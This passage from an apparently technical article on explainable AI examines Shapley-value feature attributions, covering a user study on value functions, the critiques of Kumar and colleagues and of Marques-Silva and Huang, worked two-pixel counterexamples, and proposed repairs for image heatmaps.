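*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026) measured people's decisions, but with tabular data rather than images. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in areas such as credit risk, maternal health and card fraud. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a few automatically written reasons. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

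The study compared eight value functions, which differ in how they fill in hidden features, and included cases with no explanation as a control. A network trained much like FastSHAP estimated the Shapley values for each value function, so the choice of estimator could not explain the differences. The table shows five of the eight. Accuracy and confidence are odds ratios against no explanation, and clarity is an odds ratio against the average explanation, so 1 means no difference. Lower is better on the deletion test.

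| Hidden features become | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| values from a background set | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| values conditional on the visible features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, which is a bad combination in fraud review. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, though. The best, 1.19, has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit or a small harm is still possible.

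The explanations that scored best on erasure tests were not the ones people found clear. The all-zeros reference had the best deletion score, but participants rated its explanations the most confusing. Participants also rated as confusing the version with the best insertion score, which draws hidden values only from cases whose model outputs fall within a chosen range.

According to the study, results may differ for vision. An analyst can make sense of a bar labelled "age" but not of a single pixel, and a heatmap shows thousands of values instead of four. The study's figures therefore don't apply to heatmaps. Its warning about confidence might, but someone would have to test that.

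### The wrong question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values, however they are displayed, do not match what people want to know.

Part of their case is the familiar dilemma between conditional values and splicing, to which they add a problem with copies. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 3 only when A and B are both known, so each gets 1.5. Now add an input C that always equals B. Under the conditional value function, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so the Shapley values become 2 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. The model's predictions have not changed, but A's value has risen from 1.5 to 2, and the total for B and its copy is 1, down from 1.5 for B alone. Neighbouring pixels are often near copies of each other, and enlarging a photograph creates more near copies.

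Splicing avoids this if the network uses only B, but it creates impossible inputs in which B and C disagree. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others that exploits such inputs. The model in that work discriminates on real data but not on spliced data, so its Shapley values make it look fair.

Another objection applies to both kinds of value function. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average 0, its output at (1, 10) is 10, and each input gets a Shapley value of 5 although one is ten times as large as the other. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative. The equal split is easier to defend than they suggest, because setting either input to its average makes the output 0.

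Their point about action is harder to answer. Suppose a model takes a single input x and computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. A person who wants a higher output might conclude that x should go up. But 2 is the maximum, so any change to x lowers the output.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people read Shapley values correctly. They cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

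### An irrelevant pixel with a nonzero value

In *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use a logical definition of relevance to argue that Shapley values can mislead. They call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed.

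The smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Treat its two inputs as pixels:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The image to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever the first pixel is 1, so the first pixel is sufficient and the second is irrelevant. With all four images as the background set, the average output is 0.75 with both pixels masked, 1 with only the first visible, 1.25 with only the second visible and 1 with both visible. The first pixel's marginal contributions are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to 0. The second pixel's are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25, so the irrelevant pixel gets all the credit.

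A preliminary version of the article, by Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), checks every non-constant function of four binary inputs. In 62% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one for at least one setting of the inputs. Across all functions, this happens in about 10% of settings, and an irrelevant input has the largest value in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. These results don't give a rate for image classifiers, which are very different from random Boolean functions.

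### Defending or replacing the value function

The obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because advocates of Shapley values promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a value of zero. But the second pixel in the example is not a null player, because it changes the output from −0.5 to 1.5 when the first pixel is 0. The axiom therefore holds, and the disagreement is over what "influence" means.

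Separating the background images makes the result less mysterious:

| Reference | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The first pixel lowers the output compared with (0, 1) and raises it compared with (0, 0), and these effects cancel to give it an average of zero. The values in each row correctly account for the difference between the output of 1 and the output for that reference, but the average hides the first pixel's part in both. Saving a separate heatmap for each reference, as one would to estimate DeepSHAP's standard error, would show both effects.

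In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) narrowed this criticism to the value function alone. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a replacement modelled on voting games. It gives a coalition a value of 1 if its inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-pixel example, every coalition with the first pixel is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the Shapley values become (1, 0).

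This repair suits small decision trees better than photographs. A coalition of visible pixels guarantees a class only if the network predicts that class however the hidden pixels are filled in, including with noise or with values designed to fool it. For many photographs, probably only coalitions with nearly all the pixels would meet this condition. If every pixel were needed, each would get the same share and the heatmap would be flat.

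According to Kumar and colleagues, Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly defend the spliced version, as Sundararajan and Najmi do. They add that it answers a definite question, namely why the classifier gave this output and not the output for images drawn from a chosen set. That is a good reason to choose the background set deliberately and state it next to the heatmap. Kumar and colleagues reply that the values still don't show what a particular change would do, because the effect of changing one input is only one of the many marginal contributions in the average. For a single region of a photograph, masking the region and running the classifier once more answers that question with much less computation.
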